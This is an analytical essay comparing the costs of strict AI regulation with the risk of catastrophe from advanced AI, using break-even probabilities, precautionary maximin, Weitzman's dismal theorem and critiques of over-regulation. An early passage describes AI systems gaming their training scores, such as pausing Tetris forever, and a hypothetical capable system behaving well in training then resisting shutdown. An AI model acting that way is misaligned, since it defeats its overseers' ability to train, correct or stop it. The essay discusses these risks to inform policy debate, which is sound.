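# Weighing the costs of over-regulating AI against the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI

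## The two errors and how to compare them

Regulation of advanced AI means the laws and official duties that bind companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, do research and work on a computer for long stretches with little supervision. People who want strict rules fear harms as severe as human extinction, while those who want light rules fear that the medicines, cheaper services and economic growth the technology could bring will be lost or delayed by years. Nobody yet knows how dangerous the technology will be, so a government has to choose its rules before it can learn whether it needed them, and it may never learn.

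Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes one way AI could cause extreme harm. Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs, and some systems have learned to score well in ways nobody intended. For example, one paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. A far more capable system that had learned the wrong goal would have reason to behave well during training and resist shutdown later. Other scenarios begin with people who misuse AI, such as terrorists who use it to design a pathogen.

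Writers use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes, so a probability of catastrophe means little without a stated scale. Shulman and Thornley set theirs at 5 billion deaths. Metaculus, a forecasting site they also draw on, has a question about a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. The term would cover AI systems holding power permanently, even if most people survived, but not a nuclear war that killed most people if civilization recovered, even after thousands of years.

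### Four cases

Suppose, to keep things simple, that rules are either strict or light and that the technology is either dangerous or safe.

| | The technology is dangerous | The technology is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict rules** | The rules may avert a catastrophe, and their cost is the price of protection | Over-regulation: benefits come late or never, and the rules prevent nothing |
| **Light rules** | Under-regulation: a catastrophe happens that stricter rules might have stopped | Benefits come early, and nobody pays for protection they did not need |

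Over-regulation means rules that do more harm than they prevent, counting expense and delayed or lost benefits as harm. Under-regulation means leaving out rules that would have prevented more harm than they caused. A strict rule can therefore be over-regulation even when the technology is dangerous. For example, if inspectors check paperwork while the danger comes from somewhere else, the rule burdens the public without preventing the catastrophe.

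A legislature chooses how strictly to regulate AI without knowing whether the danger is real. It may not learn much afterward either, since a country with strict rules and no disaster cannot easily tell whether the rules worked or the danger was never there.

Some writers think governments neglect the costs of regulating AI too much, and others think they neglect the risks of regulating it too little. Levine's *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025) examines what Americans would forgo under new state and local rules, after lawmakers had proposed hundreds of bills in two years. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that setting too high a bar for evidence leaves real risks unaddressed. US procedure is better at catching over-regulation than under-regulation. Livermore explains in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) that a White House office reviews the costs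 and benefits of rules that federal agencies propose, but nobody does the same when an agency decides not to propose a rule.

### Kinds of rule

The lightest rules are disclosure duties. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the uncertain scope of this duty. Outside audits are stricter, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a US measure that would add them to transparency and incident reporting. Requirements on the design of the system itself, such as a built-in shutdown mechanism, are stricter still, followed by licensing, under which a company needs official approval before it releases a model. The strictest option is a ban. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill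 on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

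Not every measure is a restriction. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, count legal safe harbors, which protect researchers from liability, and well-structured disclosure programs among the improvements that governments could make in the near term. Because measures vary so widely, no one could estimate the cost or effect of "regulation" in general, so the comparison has to be about a particular rule.

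### The basic test

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. For a catastrophe from AI, let p be its probability over some period without the rule in question, and L the loss if it happens. The expected loss is then p × L. Now let r be the share of the probability that the rule removes. What remains is (1 − r) × p, the expected loss falls to (1 − r) × p × L, and the difference between the two is the rule's benefit. With C for its full cost, the rule pays if

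r × p × L > C.

Dividing both sides by r × L gives

p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the probability of catastrophe above which the rule is worth its cost. An official doesn't need to know p, but only to judge whether it is above or below the break-even probability. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, include break-even analysis among the methods they consider for AI rules because they think a standard cost-benefit study is a poor fit when costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm could be nearly existential. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, took a similar approach in an October 2025 report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

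An earlier legal version of this reasoning is the Hand rule, named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it guards against. Richard Posner, another American judge, applied the rule in reverse in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He divided what the country spends on guarding against a disaster by the size of the loss to get the probability that the spending implies. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* reports an example in which Posner valued the loss from a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. Federal research spending of $2 billion a year then implied a probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner thought the true probability was much higher, so he concluded that the country was spending too little.

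Posner's version leaves out r, the amount by which a measure reduces the risk. Parson (2007) points out in *The Big One*, a review of the book, that if no available measure can make a disaster less likely, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero, however terrible the disaster. If a cheap measure would remove the risk altogether, the right amount may be far below the expected loss. *Reason* magazine objected to Posner's figure for C, the cost, because he had counted only direct spending on biodefense and left out intelligence work, the military and medical research with other main purposes. The magazine guessed that a fuller count would move the implied probability to somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Undercounting the costs of an AI rule in the same way, for example by including companies' paperwork but not delayed products, makes the break-even probability too low and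 the rule look better than it is.

Parson also distinguishes totals from margins. Suppose that spending E reduces the probability to P = k/E^a, where k is a constant and a measures how strongly the risk responds to money. Society wants to minimize the sum of spending and expected loss, E + P × L, and the minimum is at E = a × P × L. Spending should therefore equal the remaining expected loss only if a is 1. For AI rules, this means that a package can pass the test as a whole while part of it fails. A cheap reporting duty might provide most of the benefit while an expensive licensing scheme adds little, so each added requirement has to reduce the expected loss by at least as much as it costs.

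### A worked example

To put L in dollars, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death averted. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to avert one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. Economists estimate these amounts by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs or how much buyers spend on smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page dated March 2026, gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025, so $10 million is on the low side.

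Take a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans. At $10 million each, L is $3,400 trillion. Take also a rule that costs $3 trillion over ten years, roughly 1% of what the US economy produces in that time. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability is 3 / (0.1 × 3,400), or about 0.9% over the ten years. If it removes only a hundredth, the figure is about 9%. Changing the loss moves the line as well:

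| Loss counted | Rule removes a tenth of the risk | Rule removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans, $10 million each | 0.9% | 9% |
| All Americans, $14.2 million each | 0.6% | 6% |
| One American in ten, $10 million each | 9% | 88% |

In a survey of machine learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI. That estimate has no ten-year limit, so it does not fit the table directly. But someone who believed there was a 5% risk of losing everyone over the decade should favor the $3 trillion rule if it removes a tenth of that risk, and oppose it if it removes a hundredth. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the rule if they have different estimates of r, the fraction of the risk it removes.

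Timing matters too. If the country paid all the costs now and the deaths came only at the end of the decade, discounting the future at 7% a year would roughly halve L and raise the 0.9% to 1.7%.

The closest published precedent is Shulman and Thornley's calculation for a suite of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They put the suite's cost at less than $400 billion over ten years, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They expect it to cut the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which corresponds to r × p. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of fewer than 9 billion, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that comes to at least 181,500 expected deaths averted. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official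 range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% over the decade reduces it to $646 billion, which is still more than the suite would cost. With inputs they find more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the 0.1-point effect, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that in at least one in 1,000 of them the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade. They call that a low bar, which it may be, and say that a full defense would take more space than they had.

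### From small risks to the death of everyone

The value of a statistical life is estimated from things like bicycle helmet purchases and factory wages, and it may not hold for the end of a country or a species. Posner illustrates this with Russian roulette, in an example The Harvard Crimson retells. At $10 million per statistical life, about $1.7 million should be enough to accept a one-in-six chance of death, but most people would want vastly more, perhaps billions, to play a single round. Parson notes that in consistent models of choice the value of a life stays constant only for risks below roughly 1 in 1,000. In the worked example, a rule that just breaks even costs each American about $8,800 and lowers their chance of death by about 1 in 1,100, which is at the edge of that range. If p is 9%, the risk that remains under the rule is far above 1 in 1,000.

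At the other end of the scale, for risks below one in a million, Posner cut the value of a life about a hundredfold, to $50,000. This put the cost of human extinction at only $600 trillion, even after he doubled the 6 billion deaths to allow for future lives. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), on a lawsuit over the risk from a particle accelerator, also rejects the adjustment, on the ground that the value of a life does not depend on the probability of losing it. At $5 million each, 6 billion lives come to $30,000 trillion, fifty times Posner's figure. Few published estimates of the risk from AI are anywhere near one in a million, so this dispute matters less here, but it shows how much L depends on the value assigned to a life.

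Limited income, by contrast, lowers the price per life that people would pay when the total sacrifice is very large. The $3,400 trillion in the example is about a hundred times what the United States produces in a year, and no population could pay it. People barely notice giving up a small sum for a little more safety, but if they had already given up half their consumption, they would miss each further dollar more.

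A price based on wages leaves out some of the loss. A worker who takes a riskier job for higher pay expects family, friends and country to carry on, so the wage cannot reflect what it would mean if they did not. Livermore points out that adding up losses to people now alive also leaves out the future lives that extinction would prevent. It seems safest to treat L as an order-of-magnitude estimate and to check whether the conclusion about a rule holds if L is ten times larger or smaller.

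### What the test leaves out

The formula has no term for reversibility. It counts a dollar lost to a delayed product the same as a dollar's worth of lost life, although a legislature can, at least in principle, repeal a bad rule, and nobody can undo extinction. It also treats the decision as final. Gibson and Tang suggest that governments treat a rule as an investment they can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence comes in. A rule that looks too expensive to make permanent might be worth trying on those terms.

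The calculation also ignores doubt about p itself. An official who thinks 1% and 9% equally likely enters the average, 5%, and gets the same answer as a colleague who is sure of 5%. This is correct for a single decision with a fixed L if the aim is to minimize expected loss. It is harder to justify when the size of the loss is also in doubt. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, showed this for climate change. When people have only limited evidence about how strongly shocks will be amplified, they should give extreme outcomes more probability than a best guess would. Economists call this a fat tail, and a single figure for L can hide it. Someone who thinks no number for p is defensible cannot use the calculation.

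Much of the argument over AI rules is among four positions. Advocates of precaution, such as Tokson in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), hold that when a technology carries a real but unquantified chance of disaster, governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Critics of over-regulation expect the lost benefits to be the likelier and larger harm. Some of them want the state to enforce existing law and otherwise rely on voluntary standards, including Adam Thierer, whose case for "permissionless innovation" Winter and Bullock summarize in *Radical Optionality*. A third group estimates the harms on both sides and supports whichever policy comes out ahead. In the baseline model of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, developing transformative AI is worthwhile only if an immediate, one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. A fourth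 group thinks estimates of extinction risk from AI are too poorly founded to justify limiting anyone's freedom. It includes the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, whose view Tokson was arguing against.

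## The case for accepting regulatory costs to avoid an irreversible catastrophe

Advocates of precaution build their case on reversibility, which the break-even formula leaves out. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody can say with confidence how likely that is.
2. If the rules turn out to be too strict, a legislature can repeal them, and people recover part of what they lost, because a delayed product can still arrive.
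3. If the rules turn out to be too light and the catastrophe happens, no later decision can make up for it.
4. A government that cannot tell which error it is more likely to make should prefer the one it can correct.
5. It should therefore lean toward strict rules for as long as the doubt lasts.

The argument supports regulating AI as a precaution but doesn't establish how strict the rules should be. Someone could accept all of it and ask only for incident reports and a tested way to shut systems down, while someone else might think only a ban is cautious enough.

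Whether a rule is worth its cost depends heavily on whether it is repealed once the danger passes. The $3 trillion rule in the worked example removed a tenth of the risk and had a break-even probability of 0.9% over ten years. Suppose the danger ends with the decade but the rule stays in force for forty years at the same yearly cost. It then costs $12 trillion, and the break-even probability rises to about 3.5%. A legislator who put the risk at 2% should vote for the rule if she expects a timely repeal, and against it if she expects it to last the full forty years.

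Some of the losses from over-regulation are permanent too. Repealing a rule cannot help a patient who has already died waiting for a drug it delayed. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes a similar problem in climate policy, where greenhouse gases may accumulate irreversibly, but so may huge investments in clean technology that turn out to be partly unnecessary. Advocates of precaution can answer that a society that has lost lives and money to a bad rule still exists and can do better next time. That seems right, but the answer depends on the size of the loss as much as on its permanence.

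There is also reason to think governments will regulate too lightly unless they try not to. Livermore thinks that failing to act is far more likely to worsen a catastrophic risk than acting imprudently, and he includes advanced AI among his examples of such risks. He doesn't think US agencies are always too passive, but lawsuits, elections, interest groups and accidents in the news largely determine what they work on, and a disaster that has never happened produces few of these.

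### Choosing the least bad worst case

The best-known legal version of the argument comes from Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the office that reviews federal rules in the Obama White House. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two principles. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle covers permanent harms whose size and likelihood regulators don't know. Regulators should accept costs now so that they can prevent such a harm later, much as an investor buys an option. For AI, that might mean training inspectors before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst outcome.

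The catastrophic version relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, retells an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person following maximin takes B. But A might be the better choice if the bullet had only a one-in-ten-million chance and B almost certainly meant the slap, so the case for maximin depends on not knowing the probabilities. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is.

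The political philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable to choose the option with the best worst case (maximin) only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for anything above what that option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic, because otherwise any imaginable disaster would justify a precaution.

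AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Almost everyone would find extinction unacceptable, and many people doubt that anyone can put a probability on it. But most people care about the benefits AI could bring, and Sunstein accepts that eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He notes that the principle is trivial when the gains given up are trivial, since people should of course pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. The disputes are about precautions that would mean giving up a great deal.

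Economists objected to Rawls that only people with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Someone offered near-certain wealth with a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome would hardly trade it for a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of something even worse. Sunstein replies that such examples specify probabilities, while the case for maximin assumes that nobody knows them. He concedes that the objection has some force when regulators know a range, such as a 0.02% to 0.05% chance of disaster. He also thinks regulators can usually give a range, so few situations call for pure maximin.

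Sunstein's own test doesn't require that people care little for the gains. Regulators instead weigh how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes against how much they would forgo by being cautious. For example, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million a year, with unknown probabilities. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would require a ban. That looks foolish because a country can easily bear a $10 million loss, but a ban would look much more sensible if the possible loss were extinction. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains don't differ hugely, and caution doesn't bring extremely large losses. By that standard, testing and incident reporting are much easier to defend than an open-ended ban on more capable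 AI.

The standard objection to precaution is that it also rules out precautions, since they carry risks of their own. A rule that slows AI might delay a vaccine against a deadly pandemic, or leave the most capable systems to a less careful country. Advice to avoid disaster doesn't help if every option could end in one. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive under some conditions, and warns that regulators may also give up "miracles", enormous benefits whose probability is low or unknown.

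Defenders of precaution can reply that regulators should compare how severe each option's possible disaster is. A delayed vaccine could kill millions of people, while extinction would kill everyone and make recovery impossible. This reply holds as long as strict rules carry no similar risk of extinction. If humanity needed advanced AI to survive an engineered plague, for example, the worst case under either option would be extinction, and maximin would favor neither.

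### The dismal theorem

Maximin doesn't use probabilities, but the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion with them. His dismal theorem, developed for climate change, concerns disasters whose possible severity has no known limit. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss from such a disaster is infinite.

Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let Y be its natural logarithm. A fall to a tenth of today's consumption is then Y = −2.3, and a fall to a hundredth is Y = −4.6. Weitzman writes

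Y = μ + sZ,

where μ is the average, Z is a random shock and s is the scale, which determines how strongly shocks affect consumption. In the climate case, s is loosely comparable to how much the planet warms in response to greenhouse gases.

Suppose that Z follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. If people knew s, the probability of an extreme fall would shrink roughly like e^(−Y²/2s²), so fast that the most extreme outcomes would hardly matter. But they have to infer s from a limited number of observations, n, and their prior knowledge, whose strength Weitzman calls k. They therefore have to average over all the values of s that might be true, including some large ones. This produces Student's t-distribution, which has a fat tail, meaning one that shrinks only like 1/|Y|^(n+k).

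Risk aversion comes in through the value of an extra unit of consumption, which is higher for people who have less. Weitzman sets this value at C^(−η), where η measures how risk-averse people are. Since C = e^Y, the value in a disaster is e^(η|Y|), which grows exponentially as the disaster gets worse. Multiplying it by the probability gives, apart from a constant,

e^(η|Y|) / |Y|^(n+k).

An exponential eventually outgrows any power. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, for example, the ratio is about 0.05 when |Y| is 10 and about 23,000 when |Y| is 20. More evidence makes n larger, which delays this growth, but no finite amount of evidence prevents it. The sum of the ratio over ever-worse outcomes is therefore infinite. This sum is the expected value of one extra unit of future consumption, but the expected loss of welfare is also infinite if η is greater than 1.

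Nobody can pay an infinite price, so Weitzman added a floor, a level of consumption below which people die. He derived it from λ, the value of a statistical life as a multiple of a person's yearly consumption. λ is around 100 for an individual, but he assumed it would be much higher for the survival of civilization and used 1,000 as an example. With η = 2, welfare at consumption C is then 1 + λ − 1/C, and death counts as zero. At today's consumption, C = 1, welfare is λ.

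Suppose λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Expected welfare is 0.995 × 1,000 = 995. If people give up a fraction w of their consumption to remove the danger, their welfare is 1,001 − 1/(1 − w), which equals 995 when w is five-sixths. They should therefore be willing to give up as much as 83% of their consumption, the figure Weitzman reports. If λ is 100, the same calculation gives 33%. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer now depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured.

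William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, thought the theorem was correct but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that its conditions exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows this with a simpler model, in which the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^m, so a smaller m means a fatter tail. Expected welfare is then finite only if m + 2 > η, where η measures aversion to risk. It is finite with η = 2.5 and m = 1.5, but not with η = 3.5 and m = 1, because each further tenfold fall in consumption adds about three times as much to the expected loss as the one before. The expected loss is therefore infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Weitzman gets an infinite loss however much evidence there is because he puts the fat tail on the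 logarithm of consumption, which makes falls to almost nothing far more likely.

Nordhaus also objected to what the theorem implies about behavior. A society with Weitzman's original preferences, before he added the floor, would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20, which no real society would do. Nordhaus also found that the tail of historical collapses in consumption did not appear fat enough to trigger the theorem. Finally, he noted that the theorem does not account for what policy can change. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, their tail is irrelevant to what a government should do, however fat it is. For AI, the corresponding quantity is r, the share of the risk that a rule removes.

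Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) answers the earlier of Nordhaus's two papers. Weitzman says he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and notes that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If that function gives absurd results at the extremes, the reassuring results of Nordhaus's models depend on a questionable choice too. This is a fair point, but it makes both sets of numbers doubtful and doesn't restore the infinite loss.

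How much of this applies to AI is less clear. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among perhaps half a dozen dangers whose worst case might rival that of climate change, although his intuition was that climate change was more critical. He suggested judging each danger by how much people know about it. Astronomers have records of asteroid orbits and past collisions. Countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, which makes a disaster from modified crops less plausible. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that far exceed human ability, so AI seems closer to the poorly understood dangers.

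However, extinction is the worst outcome on the scale of losses. If everyone's death has probability p and is assigned a finite loss L, the expected loss from it is p × L, which is also finite. The only part of Weitzman's case that still holds is his warning against treating a probability as zero because it is small and imprecise.

### Small probabilities and several catastrophes

Richard Posner had made that case more simply in *Catastrophe*. In a passage that Weitzman quotes, Posner defines a catastrophe as a very unlikely event whose harm would be "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. People struggle to respond rationally to such events because the probability is low and often unknown. Posner's remedy was to multiply the probability by the harm anyway. Even at his low figure of $600 trillion for human extinction, a chance of one in 10 million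 a year means an expected loss of $60 million a year, and a chance of one in 10,000 means $60 billion. A risk that looks negligible in any one year can therefore carry an expected loss large enough to justify a serious program, provided the program would reduce that loss.

But AI is one of several such dangers. If governments assess engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and AI separately, each may seem to justify an enormous sacrifice, and no society can make all of them. Sunstein's 2024 article describes a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and just as many lesser ones, some with a 90% chance of happening. A society that follows maximin would spend heavily on the potential catastrophes and may have nothing left for an extremely bad event that is almost certain.

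Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck worked out the economics in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). They showed that even if averting each of several catastrophes is worth its cost when considered alone, averting all of them may not be. Let w be the share of consumption that people would give up to avert one catastrophe if it were the only one they could avert, and t the share it would actually cost. With η = 2, the benefit is B = 1/(1 − w) − 1 and the cost is K = 1/(1 − t) − 1. Society should choose the set of catastrophes to avert that gives the highest value of

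(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s).

When society averts more than one catastrophe, the benefits add up but the costs multiply. Suppose there are two catastrophes, and people would give up 50% of consumption to avert each one, while averting each costs 40%. Then for each catastrophe the benefit, B, is 1 and the cost, K, is about 0.67.

| Catastrophes averted | Value of the ratio |
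|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 |
| One | 1.20 |
| Both | 1.08 |

Each project is worth its cost on its own, but society should carry out only one, because paying for the first leaves people too poor for the second to be worthwhile. Policymakers therefore cannot use a figure such as Weitzman's 83% to decide how much to spend on AI without also considering how much the other dangers require.

The effect is small when the measures are cheap. If ten measures each cost 1% of consumption and are each worth 2%, the ratio rises with every measure added, so all ten are worth having. The $3 trillion rule in the worked example, at roughly 1% of US output, is in this range. A long halt to AI development that cost a large part of future income would be outside it, and advocates of the halt would have to compare it with spending to prevent other catastrophes.

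### Precaution about AI in 2026

Some AI researchers now go well beyond favoring caution. Krueger (2026), a professor at the University of Montreal and head of the nonprofit Evitable, argues for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless the world changes course, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not. He thinks other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level. He wants preventing extinction to be "an overriding priority" because he believes all other efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity dies out.

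Someone with Krueger's estimate hardly needs the asymmetry argument. At a risk of 50%, the $3 trillion rule would pay for itself even if it cut that risk by only one five-hundredth. Irreversibility matters more to people who think the risk is a few percent or are unsure how large it is. The word "overriding" is also hard to defend if it means no other goal counts until the risk is gone, because a society that acted on it could neglect the near-certain disasters in Sunstein's example.

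Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that leading figures in the field backed his warning. If control over AI systems could be lost for good that soon, waiting for better evidence before regulating is also risky. The warning doesn't establish which rules would help.

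Although Sunstein otherwise has many doubts about maximin, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as an example and writes, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." This position is easier to accept if the precautions cost little, and critics of over-regulation doubt that they would.

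## The case that over-regulation is the likelier and costlier error

Critics of over-regulation think that even a few excessive precautions would do significant harm, causing deaths as well as financial losses. They expect governments to make such mistakes repeatedly when regulating AI, while the catastrophe their opponents fear may never come. The argument is older than the debate over AI, and its most influential version comes from Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist who died in 1993.

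### Safety from trial and error

*Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) responded to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor had overheated and released radioactive gas a few days earlier. Opponents of nuclear power wanted guarantees against error before anyone used a technology. Wildavsky thought nothing new could meet that standard, and that the steam engine would never have met it, because people find out what goes wrong with a machine by running it. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers remove the faults as they gain experience. Fewer trials give them fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain.

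Aaron Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* contrasts anticipation, which means finding and preventing dangers before they do harm, with resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. In the review *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger and also know what to do about it. Otherwise, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation. He judged a policy by its net benefit, not by whether it could cause harm.

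Wildavsky believed that prevention often makes people less safe, partly because the same object can both protect and endanger them. Nichols and Wildavsky point out in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each safety device added to a nuclear plant interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that create new threats. Another reason is that a rule against new products leaves people exposed to the hazards of the old ones.

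His 1979 letter adds a less obvious reason. Small organizations cannot afford to guard against every conceivable danger, so strict prevention leaves only large ones, which tend to respond to trouble slowly and in the same way. Accidents become rarer but more likely to be catastrophic. Something similar could happen with AI if licensing costs left only two or three companies in business and everyone relied on models with the same flaws.

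Wildavsky also thought that wealth protects people, so a rule that slows economic growth causes deaths. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he observed that safety from accidents and disease had risen with industry and wealth from 1870 to 1970, except possibly at the highest levels. In an Econlib article, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old manufacturing worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* summarizes the test Wildavsky drew from this, that safety rules must prevent more deaths than they cause.

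In the United States, yearly deaths fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people in the early 1900s to 840 in 2003, and infant deaths fell from 140 to 7 per 1,000 births. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from economic growth alone, because government also grew over the same century. Short credits part of the improvement to public health monitoring, which might not have happened if governments had been as passive as Wildavsky wanted. The figures also concern ordinary hazards, such as pneumonia and factory accidents, that richer people can buy protection against.

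### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) turns Wildavsky's ideas into a policy for new technology. He argues that governments should allow experiments by default and deal with problems as they appear. They should step in beforehand only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as holding back inventions until their developers can prove them harmless.

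Nobody can currently prove that far more capable AI will or won't cause a catastrophe, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers do, they may never be able to release such a system, and if regulators do, they may never be able to restrict one.

Thierer doesn't oppose all precaution. He notes that governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and he thinks precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Human extinction would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, so the disagreement is about whether it is probable and immediate. But it seems wrong to require a high probability for a loss of that size, since the probability needed to justify a precaution falls as the loss grows. The cost-benefit analysis Thierer wants for each proposed restriction could favor a rule against a danger he would call improbable.

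He prefers education, social pressure, voluntary standards and the enforcement of existing law to new restrictions. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, similarly argues that laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection can handle much of the harm from AI. These laws mostly punish offenders or compensate victims afterward, which works for a faulty product or a fraudulent advertisement but would not work after a disaster that destroyed the courts.

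### Why governments might regulate too much

A regulator who approves a product that kills people has to face their families, reporters and perhaps a legislative inquiry, but one who delays a cure faces much less anger because the patients it would have saved usually don't know that. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too strict. Levine's paper for the Cato Institute applies the point to AI. In the short run, a rule costs money to administer and reduces output. In the long run, it prevents inventions that voters never hear about and so don't miss, which might include a life-saving treatment or an early warning of a natural disaster.

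The same incentive may work differently for a catastrophe that has never happened. Officials get little credit for preventing one, and until one happens, they get no blame for ignoring the danger, which fits Livermore's view of US agencies. Fear of blame could therefore make governments too strict about familiar harms, such as faulty medical software, and too lax about unfamiliar ones, such as loss of control over AI.

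Companies can also shape rules to their advantage. Public choice economists, who assume that politicians, officials and firms pursue their own interests, call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to oversee it. Levine expects capture in AI to occur mainly through audits and impact assessments, because a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a startup can. He thinks the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has already favored established companies in this way. Older industries also have a motive to use rules against new competitors. Thierer quotes Congressman Jim Cooper, who said, "The future has no lobbyists," and describes how American taxicab commissions tried to stop ride-sharing companies such as Uber and Lyft.

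The Cato commentary adds that rules based on a model's size or computing power favor large companies. This argument is less convincing, since such rules usually exempt small models and would affect a newcomer only after it had grown. Large AI companies can also lobby for weaker rules. Public choice theory gives good reason to expect rules that serve powerful interests, but those rules could be too weak as well as too strict.

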